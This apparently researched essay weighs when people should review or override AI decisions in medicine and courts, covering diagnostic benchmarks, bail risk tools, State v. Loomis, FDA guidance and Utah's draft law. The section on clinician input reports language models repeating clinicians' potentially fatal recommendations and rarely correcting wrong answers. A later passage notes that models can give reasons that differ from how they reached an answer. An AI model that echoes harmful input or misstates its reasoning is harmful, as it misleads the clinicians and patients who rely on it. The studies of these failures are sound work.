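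### What simulated cases leave out

Microsoft has since reported a much larger gap between AI and doctors. Its system, MAI-DxO, has several AI agents that debate the diagnosis. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025) introduced the main test, which turns 304 difficult cases from the New England Journal of Medicine into step-by-step encounters with a simulated patient. The doctor or AI decides what to ask, which tests to order and when to commit to a diagnosis.

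In Microsoft's October 2026 study in *Science*, MAI-DxO diagnosed 83% of these cases correctly. *"의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* (박, 2026) reports that generalist doctors diagnosed 22% correctly without references and 36% with textbooks and internet searches. On a separate set of emergency department cases, the system scored 80% and doctors 47%. IT之家's *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026) notes that these were common emergency presentations, so the system's advantage is not confined to rare diseases. It also reports that much of the improvement came from the underlying language models, and that Microsoft's arrangement of agents added to it.

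A doctor who insisted on their own diagnosis in all the hard cases would lower accuracy from 83% to 36%. To avoid lowering accuracy, a more selective reviewer would have to be about five times as likely to correct a wrong diagnosis as to change a right one to a wrong one. Some doctors may manage that, since recognising that a proposed diagnosis doesn't fit can be easier than finding the right one. These figures compare the system with doctors working without it, so they give a value for a but not for c or o.

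The comparison also left out the specialists and teams to whom hospitals usually refer the hardest cases. It was at least fairer than Microsoft's 2025 comparison, in which doctors could not consult search engines, textbooks or colleagues, according to The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far*.

A simulated patient can't look frightened, refuse a test, forget a medicine or get worse while waiting for a result. Published cases also come with a confirmed diagnosis, while many real patients never get one. A doctor who is unsure can treat the most likely cause and see the patient again next week, but only the final answer counts in the test. Some of these omissions favour the AI, but doctors may also do worse in a clinic than in an experiment, because they are often tired and have 15 minutes per patient.

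The simulation did not establish what would happen to patients, as EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes. Better decisions do not always measurably improve health. NIHR Birmingham BRC's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026) describes a large randomised trial in which an AI tool improved clinicians' decisions but did not significantly change patients' short-term outcomes. Many people who see a primary care doctor recover whatever the doctor decides, which makes a change in outcomes hard to detect. Microsoft has begun a study with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston.

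### When the reviewer misleads the model

The break-even rule treats the model's accuracy as fixed, but a doctor can change that accuracy by discussing a case with the model. Everett and colleagues told their AI to analyse each case independently before considering the physician's answers, but the transcripts suggested that it often didn't.

In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) tested how a clinician's input changes a model's answers, using 61 cases from the New England Journal of Medicine and eight models in 21 configurations. Each model assessed each case alone, then again with a clinician's list of possible diagnoses and next steps, and with instructions to do its own analysis. When an expert's list included the right diagnosis, the models included it 20.4 percentage points more often than they had alone, partly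 because they could copy it. When the list omitted the right diagnosis and recommended harmful steps, the models included the right diagnosis 5.4 points less often on average than they had alone. The drop was 29.8 points for GPT-4o, an older model, and zero for Gemini 3 Pro with extensive reasoning.

The models also repeated some of the harmful steps. Of the recommendations that clinicians had rated as potentially fatal, GPT-4o repeated 78% at least once over 20 runs, and Gemini 3 Pro with extensive reasoning repeated 11%. A doctor who reads such a response may mistake a repetition of their own error for independent confirmation. Review then fails in two ways, because the model makes more errors and they are the errors this doctor is least likely to catch.

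Making a model less likely to change its answer also makes its mistakes harder to correct. In a study by Lopez and colleagues, simulated clinicians argued against models' diagnoses. With more reasoning, GPT-5 kept a right diagnosis against a plausible wrong argument 93.8% of the time, up from 54.3%. But when GPT-5 was wrong and the clinician argued for the right diagnosis, it changed its answer only 26.3% of the time, down from 86.4%.

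Some simple precautions worked better. Adding a statement that the clinician was not confident let three models recover most of the lost diagnoses while keeping the benefit of expert input. Another precaution was to run each case 20 times and keep only the steps that appeared in more than half of the runs. This cut the share of potentially fatal steps that were repeated from 32.1% to 5.3% and kept 73.1% of the helpful steps.

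A hospital can also record the model's answer before anyone enters the doctor's opinion. If the doctor answers without seeing the model's output, neither answer influences the other, and any disagreement is a real warning that one of them may be wrong. The physicians in Everett's trial who answered first pasted their answers into the AI along with the case, so their answers could still influence the AI's.

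### Do judges improve on risk scores?

Courts have used risk scores for much longer than hospitals have used language models, but the scores are far less accurate. In the studies reviewed in *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), pretrial tools had an area under the curve of 0.64 to 0.73, compared with 0.63 for Epic's first sepsis model at the University of Michigan.

Such tools have changed decisions only modestly. In the first randomised field trial, of 1,891 cases, judges who saw the widely used Public Safety Assessment score followed its recommendation 70% of the time. Their error rates were not significantly different from those of judges who didn't see it. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi find no evidence that judges rely too heavily on the scores, and in one study the scores' influence declined over time.

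Replacing the judges with the tool would have made decisions worse in that court. Ben-Michael and colleagues, whose analysis the review describes, compared the tool's recommendations with the decisions of judges who had not seen them. Following the recommendations would have produced more errors, mainly by imposing cash bail on too many people who would not have reoffended.

A stronger algorithm gave the opposite result. Kleinberg and colleagues trained a machine learning model on past bail cases and simulated what would have happened if judges had followed it. They estimated that it could have cut crime (measured mainly as failure to appear in court) by up to 24.7%, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. The judges had released defendants with a predicted risk of 75% almost as often as those with a predicted risk of 48%.

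These estimates depend on assumptions, because nobody can observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released. A judge may have jailed someone for a good reason that is missing from the data. To reduce this problem, Kleinberg and colleagues used the court's random assignment of cases to strict and lenient judges. They also trained a model to imitate the judges, and it did better than they did. The model had learned the judges' general habits without their inconsistencies, so inconsistency probably caused many of the judges' errors.

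Angelova and colleagues studied 62 judges and found that a subset outperformed the algorithm's recommendations. Those judges were less likely to release defendants with violent charges and aggravating circumstances. The judges who did worse than the algorithm more often jailed people with out-of-state addresses, although an address was a poor predictor of misconduct. Two judges could therefore override the same number of recommendations, with one improving on the algorithm and the other doing worse. Overrides can also be unfair. In Stevenson and Doleac's study of sentencing, departures from the algorithm's advice tended to give Black defendants longer sentences.

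A court could try to prevent only the bad overrides. Using the same data as Kleinberg, Rambachan estimated that at least 20% of judges made systematic errors in predicting misconduct. Replacing their decisions with an algorithm's only where those errors occurred improved the results. Whether replacing every decision would help depended on how one weighs releasing a dangerous person against jailing a harmless one.

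### Is following precedent more strictly better judging?

The break-even rule works only when there is a right answer to check decisions against, such as whether a defendant returned to court. Many legal questions have no answer that everyone accepts, so it is unclear whether a judge who departs from a model's output has improved the decision or made it worse.

Posner and Saran (2026), in *Judge AI*, gave GPT-4o an appeal that 31 American federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment by Spamann and Klöhn. A court had convicted a military leader of aiding war crimes by supporting the army that committed them. The appeal turned on whether the law required his support to be specifically directed at the crimes. The experimenters varied whether the precedent favoured upholding or reversing the conviction. They also varied whether the defendant regretted the violence and worked for reconciliation,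 or showed no remorse and mocked the tribunal.

GPT-4o tended to follow the precedent and ignore the defendant's character, while the judges did the reverse. When the precedent favoured conviction and the defendant was sympathetic, GPT-4o upheld the conviction in all 25 runs, while only 40% of the judges upheld it. GPT-4o's decisions were closer to those of 91 law students who had taken the same test than to the judges'. Posner and Saran repeated the experiment with other models, including Gemini 3 Pro, and other settings. In 12 of the 14 repetitions, the decisions were also closer to the students'. Some of these models responded to the defendant's character, though not always in his favour.

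Posner and Saran reject many readers' conclusion that GPT-4o was the better judge, because it would imply that law students are better judges than experienced professionals. They think a judge's willingness to depart from a rule that would produce a bad outcome can be a strength. But the comparison with students proves less than they suggest, because students could be better at applying a precedent and still be worse at the rest of the job.

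The judges' departures in this experiment do not look much like considered mercy. None of them mentioned sympathy in their reasons. They upheld the sympathetic defendant's conviction more often when the precedent favoured reversal than when it favoured conviction, though this could be chance, since each version of the case had only a few judges. About 10% wrote reasons that contradicted their own decision, which GPT-4o never did. (The judges had only an hour.)

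A better defence of the judges is that the precedents were persuasive, not binding, and the two versions gave opposite answers to the same legal question. A judge with a firm view of the law might reasonably have reached the same result whichever precedent the experimenters supplied. GPT-4o's answer depended heavily on which one it received, so a lawyer might have won by giving it a one-sided selection of cases. That dependence makes it more predictable than the judges but doesn't show that it understood the law better.

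Sympathy is harder to defend as a reason, although Posner and Saran accept that remorse could arguably be evidence of what the defendant intended. If a judge overrides a model out of sympathy and gives a different reason, the losing side can't challenge the real one. Requiring judges to explain each override would not guarantee honesty, but it would let an appeal court check whether the stated reason supports the result.

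### When does the pair beat both?

People working with a model usually do better than people alone, but often no better than the model alone. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled 106 experiments from many fields. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone. Combining them tended to improve performance when the person was better than the AI and to reduce it when the AI was better.

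Newer reviews of language models in medicine report similar results. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that clinicians with AI did not always outperform AI alone in studies that tested both. AI also improved the quality of clinical notes, but about 26% to 36% contained factual errors. *AI Consilium* describes a later trial by Goh and colleagues on treatment decisions rather than diagnosis. Physicians with GPT-4 scored higher than those without it, but they took longer and did not clearly beat GPT-4 alone.

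These are averages, and a person and a model together can still do better than either alone if the person has information the model lacks. For example, a physician with access to blood tests that Doctronic's software doesn't have could correct many of its errors while overturning few of its right answers. Without that advantage, the physician would have to interpret the same information better than the software does.

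Sending people the right cases also helps. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* reports a talk by Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard Medical School about a study of 227 radiologists reading chest X-rays. The AI outperformed 78% of them, but its help did not improve their accuracy on average, because they gave its advice too little weight. The help worked best when the radiologist was unsure and the AI was confident, and did harm when the AI was unsure. Rajpurkar proposed that the AI read the cases where it is confident and leave the rest to clinicians, who would see its advice only when they were unsure themselves.

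Suppose that the model in the earlier example is confident in 800 of its 1,000 cases and gets 780 of them right, and that it gets 120 of the other 200 right, so its overall accuracy is still 90%. If the reviewer checks only the 200 uncertain cases, again correcting 40% of errors and overturning 8% of right answers, they fix 32 answers and spoil about 10. Accuracy rises to 92.2%, compared with 86.8% if they check everything. The real gain might be smaller, because the uncertain cases are probably harder for the reviewer too. It also depends on the model being less confident when it is wrong.

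Another option is to let software combine the two judgements. In *Deep learning-based automated detection of fetal corpus callosum abnormalities in prenatal ultrasound*, doctors looked for a missing brain structure in fetal scans and stated their confidence from 0% to 100%. A formula averaged each senior doctor's confidence with the AI's probability, while for junior doctors it gave the AI 70% of the weight. Combining senior doctors with the AI gave the right answer 98.1% of the time, compared with 96.8% for the doctors alone and 97% for the AI alone. The test used only 100 cases and the figures come from slightly different sets of scans, so the advantage could easily be chance. If it is real, a clinic could benefit from its doctors' judgement without letting any of them reject the result, but it would no longer have a human in the loop.

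## Why might a person have to decide even when the model is more accurate?

Many people would object to a model sentencing someone to prison, even if it predicted reoffending better than any judge. They might want somebody to be accountable for the sentence, or want the prisoner to be able to argue with that person. They might suspect that the model lacked an important fact, or think that a prediction can't settle what a sentence is for. Any of these concerns could justify keeping human review in courts and hospitals even if reviewers introduced somewhat more errors than they corrected, but not all of them require a person to make the decision.

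### Who answers for a mistake?

A model can't lose a medical licence or pay damages. If a doctor makes the final decision, an injured patient knows whom to complain about, and the doctor has a reason to be careful.

The person who signs off on a decision based on a model's output may have had little control over the result. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares such people to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In an automated system, however, the human operator takes the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

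One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The operators relied on a misleading reading, thought there was too much water and shut off the backup pumps. Newspapers blamed human error, but the plant's designers had given the operators no direct indicator of the water level, and its managers had ignored repeated problems with the filters that set off the accident.

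Whether it is fair to blame a reviewer for missing an error depends on how easily the reviewer could have found it. The Crown Prosecution Service lawyer who failed to look up two invented cases could have found the problem in minutes. A doctor who approves a plausible prescription without access to the patient's blood tests is much less likely to spot an error.

Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveyed 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents. They assume that people can oversee algorithms reliably, and Green concluded that most of the evidence contradicts this. For example, police in London judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they were. Green argues that oversight rules shift blame from agencies and software companies to front-line staff, and that they make it easier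 to adopt a bad tool because officials can tell critics that a person has the last word. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania uses an algorithm to help decide which reports of child neglect to investigate, and defended it partly by saying that its workers were willing to use their own discretion. The defence had some basis, since Green also cites an evaluation in which staff overrode many of the algorithm's errors.

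Green would require agencies, before they use an algorithm, to justify it in writing, give evidence that the proposed oversight works, and win public approval. This would make the people who choose the tool responsible for it. An injured person could still have someone to sue, because organisations can be liable for equipment as well as for staff. For example, patients can hold a hospital responsible for a faulty blood analyser even though nobody repeats each test by hand.

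A person's name on a decision does not guarantee accountability either. Utah, for example, plans to put physicians' names on renewals they may never have seen.

### What could Eric Loomis challenge?

People who face prison or lose a benefit usually want to know why and want a chance to answer. *State v. Loomis* is the best-known American case on whether using an algorithm can deprive them of that chance. In 2013 Wisconsin charged Eric Loomis with offences related to a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, attempting to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent.

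The report prepared for Loomis's sentencing included scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts reoffending from a defendant's criminal file and an interview. Loomis scored high on all three of its risk scales. The report included a warning that the scores were not meant to determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long, but the prosecutor cited them as a factor in the sentence. When the judge ruled out probation, he mentioned the scores, the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's record. Loomis received six years in prison and five years of supervision.

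Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, kept its formula secret. According to the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), Loomis could see his scores and a list of 21 questions and answers, including that police had arrested him 12 times. He could not see how the software weighted the answers. He argued that this violated due process, the constitutional right to fair legal procedures, because he couldn't check whether the scores were accurate. He also objected that the scores described a group rather than him and took his gender into account.

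The court rejected all three arguments. It reasoned that Loomis could correct the answers and point to other facts that showed the scores were wrong. The sentencing judge was free to disagree with the scores and so could still treat him as an individual. Taking gender into account made the predictions more accurate, because men reoffend more often than women.

But the court restricted how judges may use COMPAS. They may not use a score to decide whether to imprison someone or how severely to sentence them, and a score may not be the determining factor in whether an offender can be supervised safely in the community. They must also explain which other factors independently support the sentence. Every report that contains a score must include a warning to the judge that the formula is secret and that the scores identify high-risk groups, not high-risk individuals. The warning must also include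 that some studies have questioned whether the tool rates too many minority offenders as high risk, that nobody has validated it on Wisconsin's population, and that its designers did not intend it for sentencing.

These restrictions are hard to enforce. Chief Justice Patience Roggensack wrote separately that judges may "consider" COMPAS but not "rely" on it, and only the judge can observe the difference. The trial judge said he would have imposed the same sentence without the scores, and Loomis's lawyer conceded that he would not have challenged the sentence if it had not mentioned COMPAS. The judge may have been right, but people are bad at identifying what influenced their decisions.

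The other factors may not be independent either. COMPAS scores depend largely on criminal history, so a judge who cites both the history and the score is partly counting the same evidence twice. The court also allowed judges to use low scores to divert people from prison, so an offender who would have been diverted with a low score goes to prison partly because of a high one.

A Harvard Law Review comment, *State v. Loomis* (2017), gives several reasons to expect little from the warnings. A judge who reads that studies "have raised questions" about race still doesn't know how far to discount a score. One analysis found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, the tool labelled Black defendants as future criminals at nearly twice the rate of white defendants, a finding that Northpointe disputes. Judges also lack the information to evaluate the tool. Even the state's highest court struggled,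 as Justice Shirley Abrahamson admitted. After her colleagues refused to accept a brief from Northpointe, she wrote that "the court needed all the help it could get." A score can also act as an anchor, pulling a judge's estimate towards it even when the judge knows that the score is unreliable.

Later studies suggest that the comment may have overestimated the last danger, because American judges often depart from risk scores. But frequent departures don't show that a warning helps a judge tell a wrong score from a right one. The comment's proposal to exclude tools whose methods are secret would have helped Loomis more, because he could have used a published formula to recalculate his score and dispute any weight that seemed unreasonable.

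People's stated reasons are often a poor guide to how they decided, which is the best objection to requiring a human decider for the sake of reasons. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe research on American trademark cases, where judges use tests with as many as 13 factors to decide whether consumers would confuse two brands. Only two of the factors seem to affect the outcome. In an experiment on bail, a two-factor rule best predicted the decisions of about three-quarters of the participants. A language model can also write reasons that do not match how it reached its answer. Whether the reasons come from a person or a model, the person affected can dispute them, but disproving them may not change the result. Changing it requires someone with the authority to look at the case again.

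### What if the person knows something the model doesn't?

A model can be more accurate across thousands of cases and still be wrong about someone for a reason that is obvious to anyone in the room. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi express the difference between the two kinds of prediction as follows:

Model's prediction = f(X)

Judge's prediction = g(X, U, ε)

X is the recorded information, such as age and past convictions. U is what the judge can see but the model can't, such as remorse or a gang tattoo. The last term, ε, is noise, which covers things that affect the judge but reveal little about the defendant, such as tiredness. The functions f and g also differ, because a model treats the same record the same way every time and a judge may not. A person therefore predicts better than the model only if the extra facts improve the prediction more than noise and inconsistency worsen it.

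Wisconsin's corrections department expects its staff to disagree with a COMPAS score in about 10% of cases, because of circumstances the tool doesn't take into account. If the predictions are yes-or-no, these overrides improve accuracy only when more than half of them are right.

Angelova and colleagues found that some judges beat an algorithm. They also gathered facts from case reports that the algorithm had not used. Adding these facts helped a model predict the better judges' decisions but made it worse at predicting those of the other judges. The better judges seem to have used the extra information systematically, while the others may have been reacting to noise. More information can also make decisions worse if people give one fact too much weight. In Kleinberg and colleagues' bail data, judges overweighted the current charge, so they released high-risk people accused of something minor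 and treated low-risk people accused of something serious as dangerous.

Someone who knows the missing fact could tell the model, but they would first have to notice the fact and realise that it matters, which may take much of the skill needed to make the decision. If Adam Hart, the nurse in Nevada, had been able to enter his patient's dialysis catheter into the sepsis system, its revised advice might have matched his judgment. Older risk scores can't take in such a fact because their inputs are fixed, but a language model can use a nurse's note or a letter from a defendant's employer.

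### Who chooses what matters?

Better survival predictions can't determine on their own whether a patient should have a treatment, because the choice also depends on how much she values time spent sick from it. Suppose a model predicts, more accurately than any oncologist could, that a patient with advanced cancer will live for 24 months on average with chemotherapy and 18 without it. The chemotherapy would leave her tired and sick for much of those 24 months. If she considers a month with treatment to be worth a fraction w of a month without it, she should accept only if 24w > 18, or w > 0.75. With the same prognosis, she should have the treatment if she puts w at 0.9 and refuse it if she puts w at 0.6.

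This is a strong argument for a human decision, but the person who should decide is the patient. A doctor who insists on chemotherapy because he would want it himself makes the same mistake as software designed to maximise survival. The patient could even use a model to work out what she cares about and learn what each option would be like. If she is unconscious, a relative or doctor has to judge what she would have wanted. That judgment is partly a prediction, and a model might be better at it, although the family may reasonably care who makes the choice.

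Values also enter decisions that look like pure prediction. In a bail case, let p be the probability that a defendant will commit a crime if released. Let J be the harm of jailing someone who would have committed none, and R the harm of releasing someone who goes on to commit one. Jail does less expected harm when (1 − p)J < pR, or equivalently when:

p > J / (J + R)

If jailing a harmless person and releasing a dangerous one are equally bad, the court should jail anyone with a risk above 50%. If jailing a harmless person is four times as bad, the threshold is 80%. The court would jail a defendant with a 60% risk under the first view and release the same defendant under the second, even though the prediction is the same.

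Fairness between groups requires a similar choice. Suppose 50 of 100 people in one group would reoffend, and 20 of 100 in another. A tool flags 80% of future reoffenders and 20% of everyone else in both groups, so its error rates are equal. In the first group it flags 50 people, of whom 40 reoffend. In the second it flags 32, of whom 16 reoffend. A "high risk" label is right 80% of the time for the first group and 50% for the second. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that when groups reoffend at different rates, a tool can't normally have both equal error rates and equally reliable labels. Someone has to decide which standard of fairness matters more.

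However, legislators, rather than the judge in each case, could choose the threshold and the standard of fairness, and software could then apply them to everyone in the same way. This might be fairer than the present system, in which a defendant's freedom depends on which judge gets the case, because strict and lenient judges can agree about a defendant's risk and still disagree about which mistake is worse.

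Sentencing is harder to settle in advance because it has several aims. The Wisconsin Supreme Court lists deterrence, rehabilitation, retribution and keeping offenders away from the public. It considers a risk score a poor fit for setting the length or severity of a sentence. The aims can conflict. For example, youth raises a COMPAS score, but many people think young offenders deserve less blame. Legislators could decide how to weigh risk against blame, but they would have to do so without being able to foresee the facts of every case.

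### Is there a right to a human decision?

European data protection law gives people a limited right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing. Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, sees *Loomis* as a step in the same direction in American law. He considers whether accuracy, the individual's interest in taking part and giving reasons, the quality of the state's reasoning, or wider effects on society could justify a general right of this kind, and concludes that none of them does.

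Some of his replies challenge the assumption that people treat each other better than machines do. An applicant for welfare may find it more humiliating to have a stranger go through her failings than to deal with an impersonal system. Officials make many decisions without giving reasons, and a defendant may find the criminal courts as baffling as any algorithm. A person who wants a human judge in the hope of mercy is asking for something nobody is entitled to.

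Huq would instead give people a right to a "well-calibrated" machine decision. The tool must not depend on flawed training data, and it must meet common industry standards and respect due process, privacy and equality. His use of "well-calibrated" is therefore broader than the statistical sense, a match between confidence and accuracy. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* describes the idea as a right to better decisions, whether people or machines make them, and suggests that the public's preference for human decisions may fade with time.

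Huq himself discusses the hardest case for his view, that of Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who was refused federal housing assistance after an automated background check wrongly flagged her. The mistake was discovered only because one conscientious person looked into it. Huq answers that every system makes mistakes, so we should ask whether the system Taylor faced was flawed rather than whether it was wrong about her. He adds that letting people appeal to a human could increase the total number of errors. Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong* gives the example of wealthy parents who successfully appeal against low grades that their children deserved.

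Whether appeals correct more errors than they introduce depends on who appeals. Suppose a system refuses 1,000 applicants, 100 of them wrongly, and the official who hears appeals reverses 80% of the wrong refusals she sees and 10% of the right ones. If 20% of the wrongly refused applicants and 10% of the rightly refused ones appeal, she corrects 16 errors and introduces 9. If 20% of both groups appeal, she still corrects 16 but introduces 18. Appeals therefore work best when wrongly refused applicants are more likely to appeal than rightly refused ones. An agency could encourage this by showing applicants the information it used and asking them to identify what is wrong or missing.

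A rule like that would have suited Taylor, who complained about a false record. Huq prefers to improve the system, which might protect future applicants but would not have found her a home. His argument is more convincing when the appellant has no new facts and hopes that a person will see the case differently.

Solove and Matsumi (2024) defend human judgement on other grounds. They argue that decisions about people involve emotional and moral considerations that algorithms are not ready to handle and may never be, and that automated decisions often neglect whatever is hard to quantify. The criticism about quantification applies more to COMPAS than to current language models, which can read a person's own account of their life. The moral criticism is closer to Huq's position than it seems, because Huq also rejects machine decisions that involve moral judgement. Solove and Matsumi accept that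 people often perform badly when they review an algorithm's output, so their argument supports having a person make the moral judgement from the start rather than approve one that a model has already made.

### When is an appeal enough?

Under the argument from values, a person has to decide when the aims of a decision are still open in the individual case. In medicine that person is the patient, or someone who speaks for her. In sentencing it is a judge, who may take the risk prediction from a model but has to decide how much weight to give risk relative to blame and the chance of reform. Once legislators have settled the aim and the threshold, as they could for many bail decisions, this argument is no longer a reason to have a judge decide every case.

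When the model lacks a relevant fact, it is usually enough to let someone add it and have the case reconsidered. But a person has to decide beforehand if the system can't take in the new fact, or if the harm would come before anyone could correct the record, as with Hart's patient, who could not have appealed against the fluids.

An appeal can also satisfy the right to reasons and a hearing, provided that people can see the information and the main grounds for the decision, and that the person who hears them can change the result. But a defendant who could be jailed has a much stronger claim to a hearing before the decision than a nursing home patient whose insurer can keep paying until an appeal is over. A court can't give back a month spent in jail.

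Accountability requires an organisation that chose the tool, keeps records of what the tool did, and has to compensate the people it harms. It does not by itself require a person to make the decision or hear an appeal. Requiring a clinician's signature as well adds little if the clinician has two minutes and can't see the blood tests.

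## What do laws and court policies count as real human review?

Most laws on AI in medicine and the courts keep a person in the process, but they differ on what they require of that person. Some require only that a doctor be able to look up the basis for a recommendation. Others require that the doctor have the time and authority to reject it, or that the doctor reach a conclusion from the patient's own records. The number of laws is also growing. Tanner reports that American state legislators introduced more than 280 AI bills affecting health care in the first half of 2026, and that 33 had become law in 22 states by the end of July.

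### Could the doctor check?

In the United States, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some clinical decision support software from regulation as a medical device. The FDA's guidance of 29 January 2026 explains how the agency interprets the four criteria for this exemption:

1. The software does not analyse medical images, raw signals from laboratory tests, or patterns such as a heart trace.
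2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as symptoms, test results and clinical guidelines.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional, not a patient, about preventing, diagnosing or treating disease.
4. Its purpose includes letting the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that the professional does not rely primarily on them when diagnosing or treating a particular patient.

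Software that fails any of the four criteria is still legal, but it counts as a device, and the FDA can require its maker to show that it is safe and effective. The exemption relies on the doctor's check instead of the FDA's, so if the doctor doesn't check either, there may be no independent check.

To meet the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends that makers identify the intended users and patients, list the inputs, and describe in plain language how they built and tested the software. The output should also flag missing or unexpected patient data. One of the agency's examples of exempt software ranks cancer drugs by searching a database of clinical studies. It qualifies because it gives doctors the full study reports and lets them see which studies most closely match the patient. A tool that ranks depression treatments in much the same way does not qualify because it does neither.

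Another tool in the guidance suggests follow-up after a mammogram. Its maker discloses that the software was trained on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites, but not which facts from the patient's record it uses or which most influenced the recommendation. A doctor can't tell from the size of a training set whether the software has overlooked something about her patient. The FDA treats the software as a device.

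All of this concerns what the software offers. The FDA expects the intended users to have enough time and training, but it sets no minimum time and does not require anyone to record whether users open the studies. If a hospital bought exempt software and gave its doctors 30 seconds per recommendation, the software would probably remain exempt, because the test depends on what its maker intended.

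Even doctors who do read the sources can miss errors, as many of the physicians who tested CORA did.

The four criteria also don't match how easily a person can check an output. Software that marks a suspicious spot on a mammogram always fails the first criterion, but software that writes a page of diagnostic reasoning from a patient's notes may be exempt, even though its output is much harder to check. The first criterion makes more sense for genetic sequences, which no doctor can interpret unaided.

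Software that gives a specific diagnosis or directive instead of options normally fails the third criterion, because the FDA considers that it does more than support the professional's judgement. But under the 2026 guidance, the agency no longer intends to enforce the device rules against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. For example, software may recommend a particular antibiotic based on symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics. It may also offer a single diagnosis when the alternatives are "highly improbable".

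In practice, the software will often determine that the alternatives are improbable. A model that is confident and wrong would leave out the right diagnosis when a reviewer most needs to see it. However, lists of possible diagnoses have not been much of a safeguard. In the trial by Spitzer and colleagues, radiologists improved more with one diagnosis and step-by-step reasoning than with a list of five.

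The FDA does not relax its rules for urgent decisions. Software that estimates a patient's risk of a future heart attack or stroke may escape device regulation, but software that predicts one within the next 24 hours is a device, as is software that raises an alarm for sepsis. The agency reasons that automation bias gets worse when people have no time to consider other information.

Device regulation can make someone test an alarm before a nurse has to trust it, though it doesn't give her more time at the bedside. When she must decide within minutes, that testing probably helps her more than an explanation of the model's output would.

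### Did the doctor check?

On 24 November 2026 Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, working with Representative Dave Shallenberger, posted a draft law for the 2027 legislative session. It is open to comment, and the office calls it "not set in stone". The FDA's test is about the software, whereas Utah's is about what happens in each case. Nonalgorithmic describes three classes of clinical AI in the draft:

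- An assistive system drafts notes or suggests a diagnosis, and takes no clinical action until a licensed provider makes an "affirmative decision".
- A directive system acts first, following a protocol approved in advance, and a provider reviews the action afterwards.
- An integrated autonomous system can make a diagnosis, prescribe or give treatment "without meaningful review".

For review to be meaningful, a licensed provider must evaluate "the specific output for the specific individual" before it reaches the patient, and must have the authority to change or reject it. Five practices do not count:

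1. Checking a sample of the outputs.
2. Checking an output after it has reached the patient.
3. Confirming only that the system ran or that the paperwork is in order.
4. Letting an output go ahead unless the clinician stops it.
5. Assigning the review to someone whose workload, time or information does not allow a proper judgement of each output.

Directive and integrated autonomous systems could operate only under a regulatory mitigation agreement, the kind of temporary contract that covers Doctronic's pilot. Under the Utah Code, such an agreement can allow the use of a technology that a law would otherwise impede. It can also reduce fines and require the company to report to the state.

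Suppose a clinician approves 300 AI-written treatment recommendations in an eight-hour shift. She reads each one, and nothing reaches a patient until she clicks "approve". She has avoided the first four practices, so whether her review counts depends entirely on the fifth. If she takes no breaks, she has 96 seconds per recommendation. That may be plenty of time to approve a flu vaccine reminder if the patient's record is on the same screen, but it is far too little to reconsider the treatment of someone with heart failure who takes nine medicines.

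An inspector could spot the first four practices from how the hospital arranges its work. The fifth is a matter of degree, but the hospital could measure it by giving clinicians test cases with known errors and timing how long they need to catch most of them. If they need four minutes per case, a clinician with 420 working minutes can properly review 105 outputs a day. If she approved all 300, 195 of them would not have had a meaningful review. The hospital would need three clinicians to review them all properly.

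Her rejection rate would be a less reliable guide. If the model is right 99% of the time, a day's 300 outputs have only about a 5% chance of containing no errors (0.99^300 ≈ 0.05), so a clinician who rejects nothing has probably missed something. If it is right 99.9% of the time, that chance is 74%, and rejecting nothing would be normal. But over 20 such days, 6,000 outputs should include about six errors, and a clinician who still hasn't rejected any outputs is almost certainly missing errors.

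A hospital that does too little review would take a legal risk under the draft. If nobody meaningfully reviews what an "assistive" system prescribes, the system seems to fit the definition of an integrated autonomous one, which the hospital may not run without an agreement. The state would enforce the rules through the hospital's licence. The hospital would also have to record each tool's current version, class and intended patients, and when a clinician must review or overrule it.

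Reviewers also need to know how well a tool works. Utah's draft would have hospitals find out how a predictive tool was built and how it performs before deploying it. A federal rule requires makers of certified health record systems to disclose this information, but the requirement ends on 28 December 2026. Hospitals would then have to negotiate for the information themselves, which a large hospital group can do more easily than a rural clinic.

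### When is a score already the decision?

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. These exceptions are narrower if the decision uses health data. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention and contest the result.

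Because the rule covers only decisions that are "solely" automated, an organisation could try to avoid it by having an employee approve every output. European data protection authorities tried to prevent this in 2018 guidance that requires the review to be more than a token gesture. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data.

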